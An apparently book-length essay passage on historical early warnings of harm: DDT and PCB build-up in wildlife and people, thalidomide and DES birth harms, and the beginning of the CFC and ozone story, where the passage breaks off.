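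Hamelink (1969), in *The Dynamics of DDT in the Lentic Environment*, went further and argued that fish get their high levels by exchanging DDT with the water, through the blood and into the fat. Algae concentrated DDT about 1,000 times, invertebrates 10,000 times and fish 100,000 times. This pattern looks like build-up along a food chain, but it might only reflect how well each kind of organism absorbs and holds the chemical. The objection is serious for fish, but it doesn't apply to gulls or grebes, which have no gills and get almost all of their DDT by eating.

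The grebes returned to Clear Lake. Time's *Return of the Grebe* credits scientists with "a new ecological cycle" in which a small introduced fish ate the gnats.

### Thin eggshells

The decline of birds of prey was harder to explain than what happened at Clear Lake, where there was a chemical in the water, because many of these birds lived where nobody sprayed. In Alaska, peregrine falcons had an average of 95 ppm of DDT and its breakdown products in their dried muscle, while small birds that lived in the region all year had 0.6 ppm. In 1966 scientists reported DDT even in Antarctic animals they had collected two years earlier.

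Around 1960, owners of racing pigeons in Britain complained that there were too many peregrine falcons and asked the government to lift the bird's legal protection. The ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe organised a survey to check, and it found that the population had collapsed. Ratcliffe had also noticed broken eggs in nests, sometimes eaten by the parents, and wondered whether the shells had changed. Collectors had been preserving peregrine eggs for a century, so he could compare old shells with recent ones. He weighed the empty shells and divided each weight by the egg's length times its breadth to allow for differences in size.

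Ratcliffe published the result in 1967. The index had been steady for decades until 1946, then fell abruptly, by nearly a fifth for peregrines. Sparrowhawks showed a similar change. The timing matched the arrival of DDT, and American collections showed the same drop at the same time. When Stickel reviewed the evidence in 1968, DDT was still only a suggested cause. Better evidence came the next year, when experimenters fed DDE to mallards and the ducks laid eggs with thinner shells that cracked more often. DDE interferes with the supply of calcium to the shell.

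Eggshell thinning does not explain the whole British decline. Peregrine shells were thin from 1947, but the population did not crash until about 1956, after farmers had begun treating seed with dieldrin, a more poisonous relative of DDT that killed adult birds. In North America, where DDT spraying was heavier, researchers have attributed more of the decline to DDE.

This harm was easy to miss, since the adult birds looked healthy and kept laying. Counting adults would not have revealed the problem for years, because peregrines live long enough to hold a territory through many failed breeding seasons. Collectors had held eggshells that showed the harm for twenty years before anyone weighed them.

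### The discovery of PCBs in wildlife

Søren Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, found PCBs by accident while measuring DDT in Swedish wildlife. He detected unknown substances in white-tailed sea eagles at much higher levels than in fish from the same waters. The molecules therefore had to be persistent, and they survived even boiling in concentrated sulphuric acid.

The agency's two volumes give different dates for Jensen's identification of PCBs. The chapter on PCBs says he needed two more years after 1966 and published in 1969. Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues date the identification to 1966 in *DDT*, a chapter of the second volume. The earlier date is right for the first announcement, a short report by Jensen of PCBs in pike, eagle feathers and human hair. His full study, published in 1969, showed high levels in much of the Baltic's wildlife.

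By then, PCBs had been in production for 37 years. Bouwman and colleagues give several reasons why DDT came under suspicion so much sooner. People released DDT on purpose, so nobody was surprised to find it outdoors, and its first visible victims were birds, which many people watch. PCBs were supposed to stay inside equipment, and they did the most harm to fish-eating mammals such as seals. Only fishermen saw seals regularly, and they regarded the animals as competitors, so they had no reason to regret a decline.

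By the 1970s nearly 80% of female seals in the Baltic were infertile. Researchers found a clear correlation between uterine damage and contaminant levels, particularly of PCBs, but the seals had also accumulated DDT. Evidence from the Great Lakes helped to separate the effects of the two chemicals. Mink farmers there had fed their animals local fish, and the mink had stopped breeding. Experimenters later caused reproductive failure in mink by adding PCBs to their food.

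The mink experiments also revealed a flaw in earlier safety tests, because testing a PCB product as sold would underestimate the danger of what animals and people actually ate. There are 209 possible PCBs, which differ in the number and position of their chlorine atoms, and commercial products are mixtures of them. Animals break down some kinds more easily than others, so the mixture changes as it moves along a food chain, and some of the more toxic kinds remain. Mink fed contaminated Great Lakes fish were harmed as much as mink fed three times the quantity of PCBs in a commercial mixture.

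PCBs also reached people through food. In 1968 a leak from a heating pipe in a Japanese factory contaminated rice oil with PCBs and poisoned about 1,800 people. Heating had turned some of the PCBs into dibenzofurans, which are more toxic, so the accident is poor evidence about the effects of ordinary exposure. Studies around Lake Michigan are more relevant. They found that children exposed to the most PCBs before birth scored lower on IQ tests at age eleven and were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading.

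Monsanto responded to the first press reports by denying that PCBs were highly toxic and saying that the source of the residues was unknown. In an internal plan of 1969, it admitted that the contamination affected the whole United States and parts of Europe. It ruled out ending production because this would cause "profits to cease and liability to soar". Its silence therefore prolonged the problem, but the agency's account gives no sign that Monsanto knew about the build-up in wildlife before Jensen did.

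### The Arctic, and animals that breathe air

PCBs and DDT evaporate slowly from warm ground and water, travel on the wind and condense where it is cold. They may do this many times before they reach the Arctic, where low temperatures slow both evaporation and breakdown. Winds from western Eurasia bring much of what arrives, and migrating animals bring some in their bodies. Surveys in the 1990s found PCBs in every sample of freshwater sediment taken from Alaska, northern Canada, Greenland, Norway, Finland and Russia.

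In the 1980s the Canadian doctor Éric Dewailly was studying PCBs in breast milk in southern Quebec. He wanted an uncontaminated group for comparison and chose Inuit women from the province's Arctic coast, who lived far from industry. Their milk had about five times as much PCB as the southern women's. The Inuit ate the fat and meat of seals and whales, which put them at the end of a long food chain in which almost every animal stores a lot of fat. Dewailly and his colleagues later found more ear infections among Inuit infants with higher exposure to DDE before birth.

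The early models of bioaccumulation would not have predicted all of this, because scientists had built them on fish. A fish passes water over its gills and can lose a chemical that way if the chemical is at least moderately soluble in water. The usual test was therefore to shake a substance with water and octanol, an alcohol that behaves like fat, and measure how much ended up in each. A substance that wasn't strongly drawn to the octanol passed, because a fish would lose it through its gills.

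Air-breathing animals such as seals and people have no gills. They lose chemicals through their lungs only if the chemicals evaporate easily, and many that dissolve moderately well in water do not. Such a substance can stay in a wolf for years even if a fish would lose it within days. For example, beta-hexachlorocyclohexane, a by-product of making lindane, builds up from caribou to wolves but not from small fish to large ones. Warm-blooded animals also need far more food for their weight than fish do, which increases f in the formula above. DDT and most PCBs magnify in fish too, but more strongly in birds and mammals, as the Lake Michigan gulls suggest.

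### What people could have known in 1945

Most of the facts needed to explain DDT's build-up in food chains were known when it went on sale. Its makers advertised that it lasted, and a speaker at Müller's Nobel Prize ceremony in 1948 praised its persistence as a practical advantage. In 1945 chemists at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that dogs fed on DDT stored it in their fat and passed it on in their milk. Biologists had also considered poisoning through food. In one early American experiment, they sprayed flies and midge larvae with DDT and fed them to black bass.

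A scientist in 1946 who knew that DDT lasts for years, that animals store it in fat and that predators eat a great deal of prey could have worked out with school algebra that predators would accumulate it. No one appears to have done so, or at least to have published the result. Toxicologists concerned with human food had studied fat storage, while wildlife biologists were counting dead birds to find the effects of a single spraying. This looks more like institutional than societal ignorance, although it is an unusual form of it, because nobody had combined the findings into a warning that officials could have missed.

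Nothing known in 1946 would have led anyone to expect that a DDT residue too small to make a falcon ill would thin its eggshells. This effect is one of a wider group of disturbances to hormones and reproduction that scientists recognised only later. A cautious regulator could have predicted that predators would carry a lot of DDT, but not what it would do to them.

Build-up in food chains was also hard to check. Until the 1950s, chemists had no instruments that could detect minute traces of chlorinated compounds such as DDT and PCBs in wild animals.

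For PCBs, the agency concludes that precaution in the 1930s "would have prevented the toxic legacy that now exists". This goes too far, because the evidence of the 1930s was about workers' skin and livers. The obvious response was better ventilation, or perhaps sealing the fluid into equipment, which most people thought was already being done. To prevent that legacy, an official would have needed to ask what happens to a very stable, fat-soluble liquid when a transformer rusts and leaks. The agency also says that industry largely kept the early findings to itself, but Drinker published his, and health officials had heard them in person.

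### Typhus, malaria and the dispute over *Silent Spring*

DDT met a serious need in 1943. Typhus broke out in Naples that October, and the Allied authorities dusted 1.3 million people with DDT in three weeks. By January 1944 they had the epidemic under control.

Controlling malaria was a larger task. Health workers sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding. The malaria parasite needs about twelve days inside a mosquito before the insect can pass it on, so the spray only has to kill most mosquitoes within that time. DDT suited this use because one application works for six to twelve months, but the same persistence made it dangerous outdoors. South Africa began spraying in 1946 and covered all its malarial areas by 1958, and the worldwide campaign of the 1950s and 1960s helped eliminate the disease from many regions. The National Research Council's *Pesticides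 and Wildlife* (1970) credited modern pesticides with saving many lives and greatly increasing food production before discussing their harm to wildlife.

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, published *Silent Spring* in 1962, and it started a national argument about pesticides even before it appeared in book form. The World Health Organization gave up its malaria eradication campaign in 1969, three years before the United States banned most uses of DDT, and the American ban allowed exports. These facts weaken the claim, made by some of Carson's critics, that she is to blame for malaria deaths because the bans her book inspired took away the best weapon against the disease. One reason the campaign ended was that mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, a problem first reported in 1951 and one Carson had warned about. The National Academies' *Environmental Effects of DDT* counted more than 200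 species of invertebrates that were resistant to DDT or other major insecticides by 1972. Spraying crops breeds resistance by exposing enormous numbers of insects to the poison, so restricting its use on farms may have kept DDT useful against malaria for longer.

But the critics have a point that malaria can increase when a country stops using DDT indoors. South Africa switched from DDT to pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide, in 1996. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids but not to DDT then returned, and serious outbreaks of malaria followed. The government went back to DDT in 2000 and cases fell. Bouwman and colleagues call the situation unique to South Africa, though it strongly influenced the treaty that governments were negotiating at the time.

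That treaty, the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, came into force in 2004. It allows countries to make and use DDT only against disease-carrying insects, under World Health Organization guidelines and where they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. They must join a public register and report on their use every three years. The exemption has no end date. When Bouwman and colleagues wrote in 2013, the world was still using more than 5,000 tonnes a year, 82% of it in India, which was also the only remaining producer.

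People living in houses sprayed with DDT are now the most heavily exposed to it. In one South African study, mothers in sprayed villages were 33% more likely to have a son with a defect of the urinary or genital organs. Bornman, who led the study and co-wrote the agency's chapter, said with her colleagues that more work was needed to establish the cause. They argue that DDT is sometimes the best protection available against malaria, but that no one should call it safe. Other researchers think they overstate the danger. Either way, a risk of this size would not justify stopping the spraying where malaria would return.

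### The four dates

The decisive harm for DDT was reproductive failure in wild predators. For PCBs it was their build-up to harmful levels in wildlife and people.

| | DDT | PCBs |
|---|---|---|
| First wide use | 1943–45 | 1929 |
| First evidence of any harm | 1945–46, deaths of birds, fish and useful insects | 1936, skin and liver disease in workers |
| First published statement that the decisive harm was possible | 1955–58 | 1966 |
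| First effective action | About 1970 in Sweden, 1972 in the United States | 1972 in Sweden |

The third date for DDT is earlier than the agency's timeline suggests. The timeline begins its account of harm to wildlife with *Silent Spring*, but Carson relied on experiments from the mid-1950s in which quail fed DDT stayed healthy and laid fertile eggs, few of which hatched. In 1958 Charles Broley, a retired banker who ringed bald eagles in Florida, suggested that DDT was making the eagles sterile.

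Governments took at least twelve years to act on these warnings about DDT, but Sweden banned PCBs in paints, sealants and other open uses only six years after Jensen's first report. The DDT case had helped, because Jensen worked in a laboratory that the Swedish government had funded in 1964 to look for DDT, within a year of the Swedish translation of Carson's book. PCBs in sealed equipment took longer to phase out. The United States ended production of PCBs in 1979, some eastern European countries continued until the mid-1980s, and old transformers kept leaking after that. DDT levels in Baltic guillemot eggs fell faster than PCB levels, although Sweden had restricted both at about the same time.

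## Thalidomide and DES: harm to children before birth, 1938 to 1971

Doctors gave thalidomide and diethylstilboestrol (DES) to pregnant women in the mid-twentieth century. Like DDT in birds of prey, both drugs did the most harm to the next generation. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused limb deformities visible at birth. DES, a synthetic oestrogen, caused a rare cancer in some of the daughters about twenty years later. It also damaged the wombs of many more daughters in ways that only a specialist would notice.

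### What Grünenthal tested

The German company Chemie Grünenthal first made thalidomide in 1954, while looking for a new antibiotic. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) recounts that the drug had no effect on bacteria but put about 60% of patients to sleep. It did not put mice or rats to sleep, but they survived very large doses, which Grünenthal took as a sign of safety. In October 1957 the company began selling the drug over the counter as Contergan.

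The usual sleeping pills of the time were barbiturates, which can kill in overdose, so thalidomide, a sedative with no known lethal dose, was attractive. It also relieved morning sickness. Companies soon sold it in 46 countries and gave doctors free packets for their patients. In Britain, sellers cited its low toxicity when recommending it over barbiturates, especially to pregnant women, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*.

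The animal tests described in that review measured whether the drug caused sleep, whether it left the animals drowsy the next day and what dose would kill them. They could not show how the drug would affect an embryo. Grünenthal maintains that it met the standards of the 1950s. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, says that people still dispute exactly what the company tested and when it learned that the drug caused birth defects.

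### Nerve damage, and then the births

Soon after the launch, some patients who took thalidomide developed numbness and pain in their hands and feet, a sign of nerve damage. In September 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, already thought the safety data inadequate when she read a British doctor's letter about the nerve damage in early 1961. She asked the company to explain the damage. That May, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, because she thought something that harmed an adult's nerves might harm a fetus too.

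The company never got approval, but it had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called clinical trials. Weingartner (2026), in *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits*, reports that doctors gave the drug to pregnant patients without telling them, and that the patients' children now want recognition.

Reports of malformed babies began to appear in 1959, but at first nobody connected them with thalidomide. Two doctors made the connection independently in 1961. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe abnormalities. The usual rate for abnormalities of any kind was about 1.5%. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned Grünenthal in November and soon knew of 52 affected children. The company withdrew the drug in Germany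 that month, British sales ended at about the same time, and most other countries followed in 1962.

More than 10,000 children were born with defects. Many had hands attached almost directly to their shoulders, and others had damaged eyes, ears, hearts or kidneys. As many as 40% of the severely affected babies died in infancy, and nobody counted the miscarriages. The embryo is vulnerable to thalidomide only from about day 20 to day 36 after fertilisation, so a doctor who prescribed the drug late in pregnancy would have seen healthy babies and might have concluded that it was safe.

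### Why mice were not affected

Species differ greatly in their sensitivity to thalidomide. A dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight is enough to harm a human embryo, but researchers have given mice 8,000 times as much (4,000 milligrams per kilogram) without producing the typical defects, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*.

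Researchers took half a century to find out how thalidomide harms embryos. Cells mark proteins for destruction by attaching a chemical tag. In 2010 Japanese researchers found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, which helps select the proteins to be tagged. In 2018 two groups found that thalidomide causes cereblon to select a protein it otherwise would not, SALL4, which the cell then destroys. An embryo needs SALL4 to form its limbs and several organs. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have abnormal thumbs, forearms and eyes, much like some people harmed by thalidomide.

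Mice and rats have slightly different versions of cereblon and SALL4 from humans. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, showed that a difference in either protein can protect a species. The bush baby, the only primate known to resist the drug, has the same change as mice at a critical point in cereblon. Rabbits have the sensitive form and develop defects like those in humans. SALL4 is probably not the whole explanation, because thalidomide still deforms chickens and zebrafish, which have the protective change in cereblon. *Structural bases of IMiD selectivity that emerges by 5-hydroxythalidomide* reports that the drug also causes cells to destroy at least two other proteins that may contribute to the defects, PLZF and p63.

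### Could anyone have expected it?

*Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* gives the usual account, in which routine tests on rats found thalidomide non-toxic and so nobody anticipated the birth defects. The European Environment Agency adds that scientists commonly regarded the womb as a safe place, protected by a placental "barrier". But by 1957 there was plenty of published evidence that something reaching the mother, or missing from her diet, could deform her child:

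- In 1933 Fred Hale, an animal researcher in Texas, described a sow fed a diet without vitamin A that gave birth to eleven piglets with no eyeballs.
- In 1940 Josef Warkany and Rose Nelson reported skeletal deformities in the young of rats on a deficient diet.
- In 1941 the Australian eye surgeon Norman Gregg described 78 babies with cataracts, most of whose mothers had caught rubella early in pregnancy.
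- In 1952 John Thiersch reported deformed fetuses in women who had taken the drug aminopterin to end a pregnancy for medical reasons.

Together, these cases ruled out the idea that the placenta protects the embryo from everything. Obstetricians also knew that morphine given to a woman in labour could make her baby slow to breathe, so drugs clearly crossed the placenta. A drug company could still have explained each case away, because none closely resembles the effect of a mild sedative. Rubella is an infection, a missing vitamin is not a poison, and aminopterin is a highly toxic drug that blocks cell division.

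The ignorance about thalidomide was institutional, in that embryologists and some doctors knew drugs could cause birth defects, but the people who tested and sold sedatives did not act on that knowledge. Kelsey asked the right question without knowing of any deformed babies. The agency says that the whole field of teratology, the study of birth defects, arose in response to thalidomide and DES, but American researchers had founded a Teratology Society in 1960, the year before Lenz's warning.

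Nobody knew that thalidomide would deform children before birth, but a test on pregnant rabbits could have shown it. George Somers, a pharmacologist at the British distributor, Distillers, produced the deformities in rabbits within months of the drug's withdrawal. But if the company had thought of the danger in 1957 and tested only pregnant mice or rats, it might well have seen no deformed limbs and gone ahead.

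### DES and a trial that found no benefit

The British chemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues made DES in 1938. It was the first synthetic oestrogen that worked when swallowed. Nobody patented it, so many companies could make it cheaply, and they sold it under more than 200 names.

In the 1940s Olive and George Smith, researchers in Boston, argued that many miscarriages resulted from a shortage of hormones and that DES would correct it. The FDA approved DES for preventing miscarriage in 1947. Arthur Herbst, the gynaecologist who discovered the link between DES and cancer, writes in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (2015) that the Smiths' laboratory test did not really measure progesterone, the hormone they thought was lacking. Scientists now believe that low hormone levels are usually a result of a failing pregnancy and not its cause.

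The Smiths had compared treated women with untreated women who received no placebo. *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?* (Dieckmann, Davis and colleagues, 1953) reported a trial at the University of Chicago in which 840 women were given DES on the Smiths' schedule and 806 others were given identical placebo tablets. DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births, deaths around the time of birth or toxaemia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. When Dieckmann's group presented the results, George Smith replied: "We also wish we had given a placebo to our controls."

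The Smiths' supporters could still object that the Chicago women were healthy, whereas the Smiths had mainly treated women who were bleeding or had miscarried before. The objection was fair for high-risk patients, but it did not justify the way companies sold the drug. One advertisement recommended it "for routine prophylaxis in all pregnancies", which was more or less the use the trial had tested.

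The results were worse than Dieckmann's group realised. Brackbill and Berendes reanalysed the published figures in *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978) and found significantly more miscarriages, premature births and newborn deaths among the women on DES. The agency's chapter on DES notes that the statistical methods needed for this analysis existed in 1953. Bamigboye and Morris reviewed the trials in *Oestrogen supplementation, mainly diethylstilbestrol, for preventing miscarriages and other adverse pregnancy outcomes*. They also found no benefit, and they found more underweight babies.

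Doctors went on prescribing DES for eighteen years. In 1952 the physicians Robinson and Shettles had complained that, because magazines praised it so much, only "a courageous physician" would refuse it to a patient. Nobody knows how many women took it. Herbst gives 2 to 4 million in the United States, while the agency quotes an official estimate of 4.8 million. Heinonen's *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy* (1972) used sales data to estimate that 10,000 to 16,000 girls a year were exposed before birth in the 1960s, which suggests a much smaller total.

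### Eight cases in Boston

Between 1966 and 1969, Herbst and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital saw seven young women with vaginal cancer, nearly all of whom had a form called clear-cell adenocarcinoma. The hospital had no earlier record of vaginal cancer in any woman under fifty. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. According to the epidemiologist Clapp, one patient told her doctor that her mother had taken DES, which led the others to ask about it.

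Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer then carried out a case-control study, *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971). Such studies compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. They added an eighth patient from another hospital, and for each patient they found four healthy young women born in the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding, earlier miscarriages and breastfeeding. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 others.

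Such a small study can be convincing because the result would be so unlikely by chance. Heinonen found that at the Boston Lying-In Hospital, the heaviest user among the hospitals studied, women took DES in 1.5% of pregnancies. If DES had no connection with the cancer, the probability that at least seven of eight patients would have been exposed is

8 × 0.015⁷ × 0.985 + 0.015⁸ ≈ 1 in 740 billion.

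DES may have been more widely used when these patients were born, around 1950. But even if one mother in five had taken it, the probability would be only about 1 in 12,000, and about six of the 32 comparison mothers would probably have taken it too.

Doctors gave DES to women with difficult pregnancies, so the difficulties, rather than the drug, might have caused the cancer. The patients' mothers had reported more bleeding and more previous miscarriages, although these associations were weaker than the one with DES. Herbst's group had also got the idea from the same patients they used to test it, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely than calculated. But a separate case-control study, published within months, found the same link, and the number of cases rose and fell with sales of DES about twenty years earlier.

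### Why a common cancer would have hidden it

DES caused this cancer in only about one exposed daughter in 1,000. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites a group of 4,822 exposed women in whom doctors found four cases, when ordinary rates predicted 0.15. Those rates imply an ordinary risk of about 1 in 32,000 for these women, so an added risk of 1 in 1,000 makes their total risk roughly 33 times as high.

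Suppose DES had instead added 1 in 1,000 to American women's lifetime risk of breast cancer, raising it from about 12.5% to 12.6%. Breast cancer is so common that no doctor would have noticed eight extra cases in a city hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need to follow about 1.7 million exposed women and as many unexposed women for life.

DES probably increases breast cancer in women exposed before birth. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol*, estimated that 3.9% of exposed daughters would develop it between the ages of 40 and 55, compared with 2.2% of unexposed women. The size of the increase is uncertain, but if the estimate is right, DES caused about seventeen extra breast cancers for every vaginal cancer. Yet researchers did not report the increase until about thirty years after Herbst's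 study.

The location of the cases, as well as their rarity, helped doctors connect them to DES. The Smiths worked in Boston, so many women there took DES, and their daughters went to the same hospital. The agency thinks doctors might never have found the connection if seven hospitals had each seen one patient.

### Was DES a complete surprise?

The European Environment Agency's chapter on DES describes early signs that the drug could harm children exposed before birth, although the agency's conclusions say that the effects on the next generation "came as a complete surprise". Researchers reported in 1938 that DES caused cancer in laboratory animals, and in 1939 that oestrogens given to pregnant animals affected their young. In 1945 Karnaky, one of the first doctors to use DES in pregnancy, noted darkened skin around the nipples of exposed newborns, so the drug was plainly reaching the fetus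 and acting on it as a hormone. In 1948 a doctor named Laplan, who believed that DES worked, warned of possible "latent effects on the reproductive and endocrine system of the infant".

There was also evidence from mice that early exposure to a chemical could cause cancer later in life. In 1947 American researchers showed that mice developed lung tumours if their mothers had received the anaesthetic urethane during pregnancy. In 1963 Dunn and Green reported cervical cancer in mice injected with oestrogen as newborns, when a mouse's reproductive organs are about as developed as those of a human fetus.

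Nobody seems to have predicted vaginal cancer in young women, so ignorance of that harm was societal. Ignorance of the lasting damage to the reproductive system was institutional, because Laplan's warning was in print and doctors took little notice. But doctors didn't need to foresee either harm to stop using DES in pregnancy. After 1953 there was no good evidence that it benefited healthy women, so even a small suspicion of harm should have been enough reason to stop.

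### Daughters, sons and grandchildren

The evidence is strongest for the daughters. Hoover and colleagues studied thousands of exposed women and found that 33% had been infertile, compared with 16% of similar unexposed women. By the age of 45, 53% of the exposed women had given birth prematurely, compared with 18% of the unexposed. Many of the daughters have a misshapen womb, which helps explain these differences. Because of such findings, scientists regard DES as the clearest human example of an endocrine disruptor, a substance that does harm by interfering with hormones.

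The cancer risk may also last into middle age, but the evidence for this is weaker. White and colleagues counted 135 clear-cell cancers at ages 40 to 44 among American women born from 1947 to 1971, compared with an expected 39. They had to judge exposure by year of birth alone, and the uncertainty range for the ratio of observed to expected cases runs from just under 1 to almost 29.

Sons exposed to DES before birth more often have undescended testicles and cysts near the testicles. Herbst wrote in 2015 that nobody had demonstrated a higher risk of cancer in them, but a meta-analysis pooling earlier studies has since found more testicular cancer among them.

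There is little sign so far of higher cancer rates in the grandchildren of women who took DES. Titus, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*, asked women about cancers in 5,600 children of exposed daughters and 3,042 children of unexposed ones. The rates were almost identical, with a ratio of 0.97, though the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer cancers to 45% more. Most of the grandchildren are also too young for the common cancers. In mice, DES does cause tumours in the third generation. *Effects of prenatal exposure to synthetic sex hormones on neurodevelopment* cites an American study of 47,450 participants that linked DES to attention deficit disorder in grandchildren, but families in which women took DES may differ from others in ways that explain the association.

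### What changed after 1962

The American law of 1938 required a company to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and let it sell the drug if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed time. In October 1962, with thalidomide in the news, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. These required companies to wait for approval, show in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, and report side effects. They also generally required doctors to obtain patients' consent before testing drugs on them.

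The requirement to prove that a drug works would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It could have stopped DES, because it also applied to drugs already on sale, and Dieckmann's trial had found nine years earlier that DES did not prevent miscarriage. But when an expert panel reviewed older drugs for the FDA in the 1960s, it rated DES "possibly effective" in preventing miscarriage, and doctors could keep prescribing it.

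In 1966 the FDA issued guidelines for testing drugs on pregnant animals. Companies would normally dose two species, usually a rodent and a rabbit, while the embryos' organs were forming, and examine the fetuses just before birth. Tests on rabbits would have revealed thalidomide's harm, but these tests would probably have missed a cancer like the one DES caused, because the offspring did not live long enough to develop it.

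Keeping the young animals alive would help detect the cancer only if it were more common in animals than in humans. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, a laboratory would need about 3,000 exposed females to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. Clinical trials have the same problem. The 840 women who took DES in Chicago would have had about 420 daughters, so even a perfect twenty-year follow-up would probably have found no cases. But infertility affected a third of the daughters, so a test that raised the young animals and bred them could have detected it.

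### The four dates

The decisive harm was birth defects for thalidomide and, for DES, cancer in daughters, which ended its use in pregnancy.

| | Thalidomide | DES in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| First wide use | 1957 | 1947–48 |
| First evidence of any harm | 1959–60, nerve damage in adults | 1938, cancer in animals |
| First published statement that the decisive harm was possible | 1961 | 1971, with a warning of latent reproductive harm in 1948 |
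| First effective action | November 1961 | November 1971 in the United States |

The FDA told doctors not to use DES in pregnancy seven months after Herbst's paper. The Dutch authorities did not act until 1974 and the French did not act until 1977. Doctors in Mexico, Uganda and Poland were still prescribing DES to pregnant women in the early 1990s.

The agency's chapter tentatively dates the end of British use to 1971 or 1973. STV News' *Government apologises to DES drug victims after ITV News investigation* reports that in September 2025 the British medicines regulator admitted that its date of 1973 was wrong and that use in pregnancy had continued until the 1980s. The government apologised that November, and NHS England told regional cancer service managers about the apology the following month in its *NHS Letter on DES exposure* (2025).

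## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1928 to 1987

People can breathe small amounts of CFCs without harm, so the workers and householders who handled them had no ill effects to report. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, miles overhead, and nobody published the idea that they could destroy it until 1974, forty-four years after production began. Even the scientists who gave the 1974 warning did not expect the worst damage, the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985.

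### The safe refrigerant

CFCs replaced refrigerants such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) describe these as toxic and flammable, though sulphur dioxide doesn't burn. A leak from a kitchen refrigerator could kill. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had earlier put lead in petrol, began looking for a replacement. He settled on CFC-12 and CFC-11, two compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that the Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had first made in the 1890s. They cooled efficiently, did not burn and had very low toxicity. Du Pont started making CFC-12 in 1930 and CFC-11 in 1934. Anyone comparing the dangers known at the time would also have chosen CFCs.

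Use grew slowly at first. According to the European Environment Agency, 25,000 tonnes of CFC-12 escaped into the air between 1930 and 1948. In 1970 alone, 300,000 tonnes escaped. Much of the growth came from spray cans, which American factories began to mass-produce in 1947. A can of hairspray releases its gas within weeks, while a refrigerator may hold it for decades. By 1976 cosmetic and household sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales.

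### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Most gases that people release near the ground don't last long, because rain washes them out or they react with other chemicals. CFCs barely dissolve in water and react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere. The same inertness that made them safe in a kitchen keeps them in the air long enough for winds to spread them around the globe. Over several years, some of the gas rises into the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and contains most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃).

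Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so it shields the CFCs too. But above about 25 kilometres there is little ozone left overhead, and the light is strong enough to split a chlorine atom off a molecule of CFC-12:

CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

Two more reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen. The ClO then reacts with a single oxygen atom, which sunlight makes plentiful in the stratosphere. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine atom is free to destroy more ozone. It stops only when it ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride. Scientists often say that one chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules, which would be the average if the chance of its ending up in such a compound were 1 in 100,000 in each round.

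CFCs break up only at these heights, where very little of the air is at any one time, so they disappear slowly. The loss each year is proportional to the amount present, which means that after t years

fraction left = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the lifetime. For CFC-12 the lifetime is about 100 years. After 50 years, e^(−0.5) or 61% of one year's release is still in the air, and after 100 years e^(−1) or 37%. So of the 300,000 tonnes that escaped in 1970, about 182,000 remained in 2020 and 110,000 will remain in 2070. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, and its figures are 38% and 15%.

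Slow removal also means that the amount of a CFC in the air can keep growing for decades even if annual releases are held constant, which later mattered to the negotiators. If a country releases 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 every year, after thirty years the air contains about 25,900 tonnes of it. Only about 259 tonnes break down annually, so the total is still growing by 741 tonnes a year.

### What anyone could have known before 1974

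By 1930 physicists had measured ozone overhead from the Arctic Circle to New Zealand, and in that year Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how it forms. The chemist Weigert had already shown in the laboratory in 1907 that ozone decomposes in light when chlorine is present, and Norrish and Neville did further experiments in 1934.

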